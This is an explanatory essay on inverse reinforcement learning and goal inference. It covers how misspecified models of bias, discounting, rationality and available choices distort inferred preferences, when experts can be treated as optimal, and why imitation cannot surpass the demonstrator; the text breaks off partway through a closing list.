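An observer who treats a good baker as optimal assumes something nearly true. Whether the inferred goal is also nearly true depends on what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes and on what the observer wants to do with the goal.

### Giving in on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who starts along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns off before she gets there and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started. Her route makes no sense for either goal, because she should have kept going if she wanted the café and gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut.

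They explain the route by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she switches to preferring the immediate 100 dollars.

To see how this produces the walk, suppose $k$ is 1 per minute, a doughnut is worth 6 points and lunch at the café is worth 9. She starts 8 minutes from the nearer doughnut shop, 9 from the further one and 11 from the café. After walking towards the café for 8 minutes, she reaches the turning for the further doughnut shop.

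| Place | Value at the start | Value at the turning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6/9 = 0.67 | (behind her) |
| Further doughnut shop | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Café | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, but by the time she reaches the turning the order has reversed. This can't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because the café would be worth $9\gamma^{11}$ against $6\gamma^{9}$ at the start and $9\gamma^{3}$ against $6\gamma$ at the turning, so it is worth more in both places if $\gamma^2$ is above two thirds and less in both if it is below.

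Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals over time, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). The paper gives the example of a gym membership. Going straight home is worth 0, buying a membership and then going home is worth −1, and buying one and exercising is worth 1. A woman who buys the membership intending to exercise, but changes her mind after paying and goes home, gets the worst of the three outcomes. An observer who assumes she is optimal would have to conclude that she values owning the membership itself.

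The same observer has trouble explaining the walker's route in the lunch example. If she dislikes extra walking and both branches sell the same doughnuts, no goal makes her route optimal, so the observer has to suppose that the branches differ. One participant in Evans and colleagues' experiments did this, writing that the walker "might also enjoy the second donut shop more than the first".

An observer who assumes noisy rationality can attribute the detour to chance. But the observer must then assume that she chooses very carelessly, which makes her lunch weak evidence of what she wants.

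An observer who knows how she discounts learns much more. Let the café be worth $c$ points. She set out for it rather than the nearer doughnut shop, so $c/12$ is more than $6/9$, and $c$ is more than 8. She then turned off to the doughnut shop, so $c/4$ is less than $6/2$, and $c$ is less than 12. She therefore prefers the café, but not by enough to keep walking to it when the doughnut shop is close.

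If someone without this weakness, who didn't mind the distance, had walked to the café, we would have learned only that $c$ is more than 6. Chan, Critch and Dragan describe this effect in *Human irrationality*, where an optimist who walks near a hole reveals more than a rational person who avoids it.

The observer can tell which option she prefers without knowing $k$ exactly. For any positive $k$, the café must be worth more than the doughnut, because she passed up the closer doughnut to set out for the café. But the inferred strength of that preference depends on $k$. If $k$ were 3, the same walk would put $c$ anywhere between about 8.2 and 15.

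The observer also has to know whether the demonstrator foresees her own weakness. In Evans and colleagues' example, a walker who expects to give in to temptation takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop. An observer who doesn't know why she took the detour could wrongly infer that she likes walking.

Evans and colleagues then gave their method one person's choices for three lunches. She went to the doughnut chain twice and to the café once, taking the long way round to the café. When the method allowed for temptation, it put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. When it didn't, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café lunch as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the same lunches to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

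This isn't strong evidence about how people judge such cases, since a split of 27 to 23 could easily arise by chance. The 59 per cent figure also depends on how likely the observer thought careless choices were beforehand. The experiment does show that two observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same three lunches because they assume different planners.

People's explanations also depended on what they already knew about the walker. In an experiment with 120 people, those who had seen evidence that she liked the café before they saw the doughnut lunch rated temptation as the best explanation. People without that evidence more often thought that she didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the further one.

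### What counts as getting the goal right

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to describe every kind of demonstrator that a given behavioural model can cope with. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and $g$ the demonstrator's actual planner. If the true reward function is $R^\star$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^\star)$ and, given unlimited data, settles on some reward function $R_h$ for which

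$$f(R_h) = g(R^\star).$$

The model is misspecified if $f$ and $g$ differ. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets four conditions:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the observer ends up with a goal equivalent to the true one.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the observer would have got the goal right if the model had been true.
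- The model $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
- There is at least one reward function for which $f$ and $g$ give different policies.

The inferred reward function can be equivalent to the true one by either of two standards. The looser standard requires both to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a helper who can always get the woman what she wants most. The stricter one requires both to rank all policies in the same order, which a helper needs when the best option isn't available, for instance when the bakery shuts for August.

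The stricter standard also covers policies that involve chance. Suppose the woman scores the bakery at 3, a café at 2 and the gym at 0. Going to the café every day scores 2, which is better than the average of 1.5 from tossing a coin between the bakery and the gym. To get every such comparison right, an observer has to know the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores as well as the ranking of the three places.

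### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality assumption is not robust to any misspecification. Let $f$ return all the optimal actions in every situation, and suppose that it were robust to some other planner $g$. For any reward function $R$, the third condition gives a reward function $R'$ for which $f(R') = g(R)$. By the first condition, $R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies, so $f(R') = f(R)$. Then $g(R) = f(R)$ for every $R$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is a different planner.

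The test covers every goal the demonstrator might have had, and failing for one of them is enough to fail the test. For example, a baker who is optimal at everything except flooding his kitchen fails, even though an observer who assumes he is optimal will go wrong only if he wants to flood his kitchen. The result therefore shows that there is no margin within which the assumption is guaranteed to be safe, but not that small departures from optimality usually lead to large errors.

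Even when the demonstrator is optimal, the best actions seldom show how the others compare, so the assumption fails the stricter standard too. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate find that the assumption can meet that standard only in an environment with one situation and two actions, like the bare fork in the road.

Noisy rationality does better. By the looser standard, it is robust to exactly those planners that give every action some chance and satisfy

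$$\operatorname{argmax}_a \, \pi(a \mid s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \, Q^\star(s,a)$$

in every situation $s$, where $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. In words, the actions the demonstrator takes most often have to be the best ones. Mistakes can be common, and they don't have to be rarer when they cost more. If there were five roads at the fork, the woman could take the best one on 24 mornings out of 100 and each of the others on 19, and the observer would still identify the best. (Skalse and Abate think that the requirement to give every action some chance could probably go, because a sensible method would treat an action it never sees as merely rare.)

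The walker who turns off for a doughnut breaks this condition if she does so on most days. Someone acting sensibly can break it too. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that has several changes but is slightly faster if she catches every connection. If she knows she tends to miss connections, she may usually take the direct train, although a traveller who never made mistakes would take the faster route. An observer who assumes noisy rationality could conclude that she dislikes changing trains.

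That example belongs to a third common model, maximum causal entropy. In this model, the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping her choices random, so she avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate place the model's tolerance between that of optimality and that of noisy rationality.

By the stricter standard, noisy rationality tolerates an error in the rationality parameter and nothing else. The parameter can even differ from one goal to another, but the demonstrator's mistakes must follow the exponential formula exactly. The woman who scores the bakery at 3, the café at 2 and the gym at 0 shows what can happen when they don't:

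| How often she goes to each place | What an observer with $\beta = 1$ infers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery 60%, café 10%, gym 30% | Gym better than café by 1.1 points | Takes her to the gym when the bakery is shut |
| Bakery 60%, café 30%, gym 10% | Café 61% of the way from gym to bakery (really 67%) | Misjudges a few gambles, for a loss of at most 0.16 points |

In the top row, she goes to the gym out of habit when she isn't thinking. The observer's mistake does no harm while the bakery is open, but on the first day of August she loses 2 points because of it. In the bottom row, the observer's inference is nearly right. The framework counts both rows as failures because it classifies reward functions only as equivalent or not equivalent.

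### A small error about patience

The observer can also be wrong about how much the demonstrator values later rewards (the discount factor) or how actions change the environment (the transition probabilities). Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that none of the usual models tolerates any error in either, even by the looser standard, except that an error in the discount factor is harmless in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. At the time, they thought the inferred goal would presumably be close to the true one if the assumed values were close to the true values.

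Measuring how wrong an inferred goal is requires defining how close two goals are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why subtracting one reward function's scores from another's doesn't work. A reward function that gives the bakery 100 points and the gym 0 is far from one that gives them 1 and 0, though both describe someone who wants bread. One that gives the bakery 0.01 and the gym 0 is very close to one that gives them 0 and 0.01, though they describe opposite goals.

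The distance they use instead first removes any differences that can't change the order of policies, then rescales each reward function to the same length. The distance is half the gap that remains. It is 0 if the two reward functions put all policies in the same order, and at most 1, the distance between a reward function and its exact opposite.

Using this measure, Skalse and Abate found that their earlier guess was wrong. A reward function learned with one discount factor and used with another can be at distance 1 from the true one, however close the two factors are. The same is true when the transition probabilities differ in only one situation.

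The cause is potential-based shaping, which adds rewards that cancel over time. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 per day and the woman's is really 0.91. We can take any reward function that fits her behaviour and add a prize of 900 points for entering the gym and a penalty of 1,000 points the day after. Discounted at 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 points on the day of the visit and cancels the prize, so the observer thinks the new reward function fits her behaviour equally well. Discounted at 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 points, so each visit loses her 10 points. If we instead add a penalty of 900 points for entering and a prize of 1,000 points the day after, each visit earns her 10 points. Either amount far outweighs a pastry worth 1 point. If the two discount factors were ten times closer, a prize and a penalty ten times larger would have the same effect.

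It is implausible that a woman gets 900 points for walking into a gym and loses 1,000 the next day. A method that favours small scores wouldn't select that reward function, so the theorem matters mainly for observers who have no view about which goals are plausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such negative results may not hold if the observer can restrict the candidates in advance. For example, if only one event carries any reward, patience no longer affects which policy is best. And if the set the observer considers is 95 per cent likely to contain the true reward function, a guarantee that holds throughout that set holds with at least 95 per cent probability.

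The example of the baker's oven is probably a better guide to what happens in practice. An observer who misjudged the baker's patience got the value of heat wrong by nearly half, but still inferred that the baker wanted the oven hot.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If the gym is closed and only the woman knows, the observer will take every left turn as evidence that she prefers buying bread to going to the gym.

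### Small errors in behaviour

Sometimes the demonstrator departs from the model by only a percentage point here and there. Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. At the fork, with a rationality parameter of 1, a woman who prefers the bakery by 0.02 points turns left on 50.5 per cent of mornings, and one who prefers the gym by 0.02 points does so on 49.5 per cent. A departure of one percentage point from the model can therefore reverse the inferred goal.

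If the woman is as careful as the observer assumes, this error hardly matters, since she loses only 0.02 points a day by going to the wrong place. But if she pays almost no attention to the fork and her true parameter is 0.02, the same behaviour means she prefers one place by a full point. The observer therefore needs the most caution with people who choose nearly at random. When someone turns left on 73 per cent of mornings, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred difference in value between the two places by only about 0.05.

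In a more hopeful result from 2023, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan identified conditions under which the error in the behavioural model limits the error in the inferred reward. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. Another, which many of their results use, is strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour falls at least as steeply as some fixed parabola as the observer moves away from the best-fitting reward function, so a small change in the data can't move the best fit very far.

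At the fork, with a rationality parameter of 1, the sharpness of the peak is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of left turns. It is 0.25 if she turns left on half of mornings and about 0.01 if she turns left on 99 per cent of them.

| Change in her behaviour | Change in the inferred difference |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% left turns | 0.04 |
| From 99% to 98% left turns | 0.70 |

One extra slip in a hundred distorts the inferred strength of a preference far more in a nearly perfect demonstrator than in a careless one. The direction of the preference is clear whether the demonstrator chooses the preferred option 98 or 99 per cent of the time.

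Skalse and Abate make three objections to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's bound: several reward functions nearly always fit the behaviour equally well, the paper leaves open whether strong log-concavity should normally hold, and it measures error by subtracting scores. These objections are fair, but an observer can sometimes get a unique answer by fixing some scores in advance, as economists do. The bound then applies if the other conditions hold, though the fixed scores may be wrong.

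Villin and colleagues proved a bound in 2026 for an observer who watches an expert in several environments. The expert may depart from the assumed noisy rationality, as long as a single reward function close to the true one explains his behaviour in every environment. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task's aim, or more or less careful than the observer thinks.

The loss from using the inferred reward function is then at most a constant multiple of the sum of the usual error from limited data and the expert's own loss. More demonstrations reduce only the error from limited data. If the expert differs from the assumed model only in his rationality parameter, the bound on his loss grows with the square of the relative error in that parameter, so a 20 per cent error makes the bound about four times as large as a 10 per cent error does.

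This guarantee is useful if someone wants a machine to do roughly as well as a good expert, but it does little for someone who wants help with a weakness, because the machine can meet it while doing as badly as she already does.

Results from experiments with simulated demonstrators fall between the hopeful theorems and the discouraging ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many models of bias from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, these tests confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also showed that the errors can shrink as the model becomes more accurate. The exact planner in Shah and colleagues' simulations and the maximum-entropy method in Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests both failed badly when the demonstrators didn't fit the model.

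These findings are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which cover the worst reward function that fits the behaviour, even one with huge prizes and charges at the gym. A simulation measures the error for the goals its designers chose and the reward function the method inferred. The simulations are more informative for deciding whether to trust a method on a particular task, provided the simulated people make the same mistakes as the real ones.

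### A definite answer from a false model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the estimates aren't flexible enough to fit the behaviour, from behavioural misspecification, where the person doesn't make decisions as the model assumes. In the behavioural case, the method doesn't visibly fail. It still returns a single, well-defined reward function, because some noisily rational agent would act exactly as the person does, and the scores fixed in advance determine which of that agent's possible reward functions is returned. That function need not be the person's own.

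The paper's accuracy guarantees apply to the reward function of that imagined agent. More data shrinks the margin of error around it, whether or not the real person resembles the agent. An observer who reports that the woman prefers the bakery by 1 point, give or take 0.04, has precisely measured what she would want if she were noisily rational.

Bad predictions can reveal that something is wrong. When Evans and colleagues left temptation out of their method, it could only treat one of the three lunches as noise, and its predictions about future lunches became vague. Skalse and Abate also cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard models.

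A model can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong goal. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that assumes he is roughly rational will correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow, so its misunderstanding of what he wants won't show up as a prediction error.

Noisy rationality's tolerance of mistakes makes this problem worse. Once an observer has ruled out that the expert is exactly indifferent between the options, a single lapse contradicts strict optimality and prompts a search for a better model, whereas no mixture of choices at a single fork can contradict noisy rationality. So although noisy rationality handles mistakes better, an observer who assumes it is less likely to notice a mistake it can't handle.

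### Which errors do harm

Random slips matter little if an observer only wants to know what someone likes best. Suppose that on one morning in five the woman isn't paying attention and picks one of the two roads with equal odds, and otherwise takes the better one. She will take the better road on 90 per cent of mornings, whether it is better by a tenth of a point or by ten points. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer which road she prefers but misjudge how strongly she prefers it.

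Errors the observer can't detect aren't always the worst ones. Watching someone choose at one fork, however many times, can't reveal that the observer has assumed the wrong rationality parameter, but this error doesn't change the inferred order of that person's preferences.

A systematic error is more dangerous, and its harm isn't proportional to its size. If the woman wants the gym but the smell of bread draws her left on 49 per cent of mornings, the observer will correctly infer that she prefers the gym, but at 51 per cent the observer will infer the opposite. A nearly true assumption therefore gives a nearly true goal only if the gap between the assumption and the truth doesn't cross the 50 per cent mark.

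The observer is more likely to find such an error if its cause varies. If the smell reaches the fork only when the wind is in the east, her turns will vary with the wind, which a fixed liking for bread or exercise wouldn't explain. The observer still won't know which of her choices she would stand by, but will have a reason to ask her. The smoker's behaviour offers no such clue if he smokes on the same occasions every day, so a machine that assumes he is roughly rational will infer that he wants to smoke and keep him supplied with cigarettes.

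## When is it justified to treat an expert as optimal?

An observer could avoid mistakes like the one about the smoker by assuming optimality only for people who are good at getting what they want. But to identify those people, the observer seems to need to know what they want.

### The standard behind the word "expert"

To call someone an expert, we have to say what they are an expert at, and that already states part of their goal. We took the baker for an expert because he has run his oven for twenty years and people queue for his bread, which suggests he is good at making bread. If his aim were to burn as little wood as possible, he would be bad at it, since he adds a log every hour. Likewise, the woman at the fork is excellent at getting to bakeries but bad at getting to gyms.

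So an observer argues in a circle by reasoning that the baker is an expert, is therefore optimal, and therefore wants a hot oven. To call the baker an expert, the observer had to assume that he wanted to bake well, and the conclusion repeats that assumption.

Often, though, we know someone's goal roughly and want to infer the details. Suppose the baker can burn 10 logs a night for bread of quality 8, or 14 logs for bread of quality 9, and he burns 14. If he is optimal, he values a log at no more than a quarter of a point of quality, because he burned four more logs to gain one point. But his reputation doesn't justify assuming he is optimal here. It is evidence that he is good at making bread, which we already knew he wanted to do, but his customers don't know whether he thinks about wood. If he has never looked at the bill, he might value a log at a full point and be grateful to anyone who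 pointed out the waste.

To get out of the circle, the observer needs evidence of competence that comes from somewhere other than the behaviour in question.

### Ratings, tests and stated goals

Chess players have ratings based on their wins and losses against other rated players, so we can identify a master without interpreting their moves. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, say that such measures are rare. In most of the professions that Klein and his colleagues study, researchers identify experts by asking their peers. If firefighters say that a fire wouldn't have spread as far under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein also want evidence that the consensus reflects real success, because a whole profession can agree and be wrong.

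When the standard for success is public, there is less to infer from an expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust use chess as their example of a task with a known reward (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Machines have become superhuman at chess by playing against themselves for that reward, without anyone having to infer what masters want.

But a rating becomes useful again when the same person may have a goal other than winning. Suppose a master plays his six-year-old daughter and leaves his queen undefended. That game alone doesn't show whether he blundered or meant to lose. His tournament record makes a blunder unlikely, so he probably wants her to win. The observer has measured his skill in tournaments, where his goal was known, and used it to infer his goal in the game with his daughter. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm and Everitt and colleagues' tests of language models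 both rely on known goals in this way.

An expert's competence at one task justifies treating them as optimal at another only if it carries over, and Kahneman and Klein think it often doesn't. They call an expert's skill "fractionated" when it covers some tasks but not others that look similar, and believe this is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good with figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. The observer also can't rely on experts to say where their skill ends, since people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

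We could also ask the expert what the goal is. As Dennett's man under the tree showed, this helps only if the expert wants to tell us the truth. Even when people answer honestly, Dennett says, language makes them state desires more exactly than they have them. Someone who orders baked beans doesn't expect the waiter to ask how many, but once he has named a number, he may feel bound to want it. A baker who has to say how many logs a better crust is worth may likewise give a figure he has never used.

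People can say more about the general rules they want their choices to follow. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which standard rules of rational choice they wanted to satisfy, then had them make choices between lotteries that might break those rules. When a choice broke a rule they wanted to satisfy, participants could reconsider, and many changed the choice to fit the rule. This is good evidence that the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because someone can follow all the rules while wanting almost anything.

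### What practice teaches

When nobody has measured an expert's performance, an observer can ask how the expert learned. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Kahneman and Klein give two such conditions. The expert must work where observable signs are reliably connected with what happens next, and must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

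Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who went through particular cases with them found the signs they were using, including some not yet in the medical literature. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so they can learn little from experience.

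In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task, as opposed to the person doing it. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

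The observer can check these conditions without interpreting the expert's choices, but feedback makes people better at whatever it measures. If the baker hears every morning whether his customers liked the bread but sees a wood bill only once a year, he will become better at baking than at saving wood.

Feedback can also mislead experts. An early twentieth-century physician often predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Judging by his record, an observer would have called him a superb diagnostician, but an observer who knew about germs and assumed he was competent would have concluded that he wanted his patients to catch typhoid.

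Even good practice doesn't make anyone optimal, and a clinician who is far better than a beginner can still fall well short. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best of their colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the available information, which is a much harder test. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, simple formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight. Kahneman and Klein point out that these tasks were generally noisy or very complicated, and that people usually find simple, reliable signs where they exist.

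### What survival shows

Dennett had a more general reason for expecting competence. He thought treating people as rational works because "evolution has designed human beings to be rational", so they believe and want roughly what they ought to. He called this answer true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the brain achieves rationality, and he added that nobody is perfectly rational.

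Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, whatever those creatures want. Paul Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, wrote that if someone did find a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what a helper is looking for. A taste for rich food presumably helped the woman's ancestors survive when food was scarce, so evolution may have made her very good at finding bread, whether or not she now wants to go to the gym. Her desire for bread is real, as Dennett could point out, but so is her resolution to exercise, and we can't infer from her ancestors' survival which of the two she would put first.

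A business can survive in a market without achieving what its owner wants, so its survival doesn't justify treating the owner as optimal. Suppose a baker opened a shop to bake his grandmother's rye loaf, found that nobody bought it, and has made white rolls for the twenty years since. An observer who treats him as optimal because badly run bakeries close will conclude that he wants to sell white rolls. But the shop has survived because the rolls sell well enough to cover the rent, which they would do whatever he wanted.

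Some people also survive by luck. If 1,000 traders each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, we would expect about one of them to do it ten years in a row. That trader's clients may believe the trader is skilled. Kahneman and Klein say that people who succeed by chance are prone to believe in their own skill too, and that finance offers many examples.

### Betting on a coin

Markets don't quickly remove everyone who does badly, either. Terrance Odean and Brad Barber found that small investors traded so often that the costs substantially reduced their returns. The investors may have enjoyed trading, or they may have wrongly thought that they could pick winning stocks. An observer who assumes the investors were optimal has to conclude that they enjoyed trading.

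Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way of testing the second. The observer starts with a choice where the person's goal is obvious, uses it to find out what the person believes, and then uses those beliefs to infer goals that are less obvious. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate this with bets on a fair coin:

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
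|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | $90 |
| B | $85 | $120 |

Bet A pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, while bet B pays $120 on tails and $85 on heads. Anyone who knows the coin is fair, prefers more money to less and doesn't care which side comes up will therefore choose A. The woman in the example chooses A when she hasn't seen any tosses, but B after three heads in a row. Either she has acquired a strange wish to get the larger payout on tails or, much more plausibly, she thinks tails is due. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake and thinks heads is due.

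The observer can now use her mistake to learn which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she turns down a bet that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. An observer who thinks she judges the coin correctly can't explain this choice, because both bets give the same chance of each fruit and she took the smaller one. But if she expects tails, she gave up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she expected, so she prefers oranges. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, which again suggests that she prefers oranges.

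The observer assumes that she is good at getting more money when she thinks she knows how, which hardly anyone would doubt, but not that she is good at choosing between gambles. The argument still assumes competence, but in an easier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that every method needs assumptions that choices can't confirm. For example, a person who always chooses cake over a painful death could still be happiest if that death were imposed on her. We rule this out by common sense, since no experiment on her choices could do so.

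The method fails if the person already has a stake in the outcome. An investor whose savings are in shares needs money most when the market falls, so she may bet on a fall without expecting one.

It is also less decisive about people's beliefs about themselves. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, suggest letting someone attach a small payment to one of her future options, which she collects only if she later chooses that option. In their example, someone bets that she will exercise, would commit herself to exercise if she could, and then watches television every time. The woman at the fork might lose her bet the same way. But if she sometimes goes to the gym, she may have placed the bet to give herself a reason to go, and Köszegi and Rabin admit they haven't found a way to measure beliefs in such cases.

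Even a clear mistake can have two explanations that call for opposite kinds of help. They describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetic, predicts that she will, and then asks for it during labour. If she couldn't imagine beforehand how bad the pain would be, her later choice is the better guide. If she gave in to the pain against her considered wishes, her earlier preference is the better guide. They recommend looking for other situations in which the two theories predict different behaviour. The friend at the fork needs the same kind of evidence, because a lost bet shows that the woman misjudged herself but not whether her evening or morning preference is the better guide.

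### What the shopper could see

Even a fully competent demonstrator can mislead an observer who is wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. She misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

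The inference gets worse if the observer also leaves out options she considered. Suppose she noticed only a £4 packet and a £5 packet, and bought the £4 one. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that each extra pound lowers a packet's value to her by one point or raises it by one, and assumes she is noisily rational with a parameter of 1.

| Prices the observer thinks she considered | What the observer concludes |
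|---|---|
| £4 and £5 (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that she prefers to pay less |
| £2, £3 and £4 | 7.4 to 1 that she prefers to pay more |
| £2, £3, £4 and £5 | 2.7 to 1 that she prefers to pay more |

In the middle row, her purchase looks like the worst available for someone who wants to save money, so the observer becomes confident of the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids where people had to cross lava to reach a goal. When the person chose the better of two poor routes, and the robot wrongly assumed that shorter and safer ones were also available to her, it inferred that she liked long routes through lava.

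The robot's loss is how much worse it did than it would have done with the correct list of options. When its list contained everything the person had considered plus something better, the average loss was 0.23. When the list contained something better but left out some of what she had considered, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. When it contained nothing better than her best option, the average was close to zero. The typical loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot often ended up with the same plan as it would have with the correct list.

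Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that observers err towards a long list. This reduces the damage in the table above, though the observer in the bottom row still gets the wrong answer. The researchers drew most of their lists at random, which they admit isn't realistic, so we can't learn much about shops from the sizes of these losses. But the direction of the worst error doesn't depend on the grids.

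The expert's knowledge matters for the same reason. A baker who can smell that a log is damp may leave it out of the fire, and an observer who can't smell it will think he was saving wood. The time and effort a choice takes matter as well. The shopper may have seen the other packets and decided that saving a pound wasn't worth a minute of reading labels. In that case she chose well, given a goal that includes saving time. An observer can explain the same purchase as a limited choice, a mistake or a sensible way to save effort, and would infer different preferences about peanuts from each explanation.

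### Copying, predicting and improving

How good the expert must be depends on what the observer wants to do with the inferred goal.

An observer can copy an expert in familiar conditions without assuming that the expert is optimal. Rawat and Rust note that imitation learning doesn't make this assumption. If a machine infers a reward function in order to imitate the expert, Skalse and Abate say that the function only has to help with the copying and needn't represent what the expert wants. For example, Google Maps could match more of its users' routes by assigning a high reward to a gate that nobody valued.

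Predicting what an expert will do in new conditions also requires assuming that the expert will pursue the old goal about as well as before. That may be reasonable for car buyers who have time to get used to a new tax. But an expert whose skill comes from practice may lose it in unfamiliar conditions, where the observer has no data. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. An observer who treats their captain as optimal will predict the best response to that fire, but the captain may well do what has always worked in ordinary buildings. The prediction can therefore be wrong even if the observer has inferred the captain's goal correctly.

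The last purpose is to do better than the expert at the expert's own goal, and here the optimality assumption defeats itself. Suppose the observer infers a reward function $\hat R$ for which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal. Then

$$V_{\hat R}^{\pi} \le V_{\hat R}^{\pi_E} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

as long as the environment and the available actions stay the same. By the inferred goal, nothing could improve on what the expert already does. If the baker burns too much wood, a machine that learned from him will count the waste as part of the plan.

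Christiano makes this point about all models of behaviour. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he imagines an observer who knows a person's whole policy, but he also gives the observer unlimited computing power. He calls working out what that person wants the "easy" goal inference problem, because real observers have much less information and computing power, yet in 2015 he thought it was wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to separate the behaviour worth keeping from the rest.

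He doubted that such a model would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Machines can't learn it in the usual way either, because models are usually judged by how well they predict behaviour, and a good prediction includes the mistakes. He accepted that simple models of error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company.

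An experiment Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 might look like a counterexample. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and for each clinician he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test scores. The formulas imitated the clinicians imperfectly, but their diagnoses of new cases were almost always more accurate because, unlike the clinicians, they gave the same answer every time they got the same scores.

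This fits Christiano's argument, because the formula contains a simple model of mistakes, which counts any inconsistent judgment as a mistake. If a clinician always gave one score too much weight, the formula would do so too. Goldberg could tell that the formulas were better only because he had a separate classification of the patients, and nobody has a separate classification of the woman's mornings.

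A machine can sometimes outdo an expert without correcting any mistakes. The baker checks his oven once an hour, and a machine could check it every minute. If he does the best he can with hourly checks, the machine can pursue the same goal with better means. But the observer has to know that he checks hourly because he has other work, not because he likes the oven to cool a little in between. As with the shopper, the inference depends on which options the baker really had.

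### A chess master, a doctor and a shopper

Skalse and Abate proved exactly which departures from each standard behavioural model leave the inferred goal intact, but an observer can apply their result only by knowing how the expert departs from the model. The following list is for an observer who doesn't know that. It is an analysis drawn from the sources above, and no theorem stands behind it. Treating an expert as optimal seems reasonable if:

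- something other than the behaviour in question shows roughly what the expert is aiming for;
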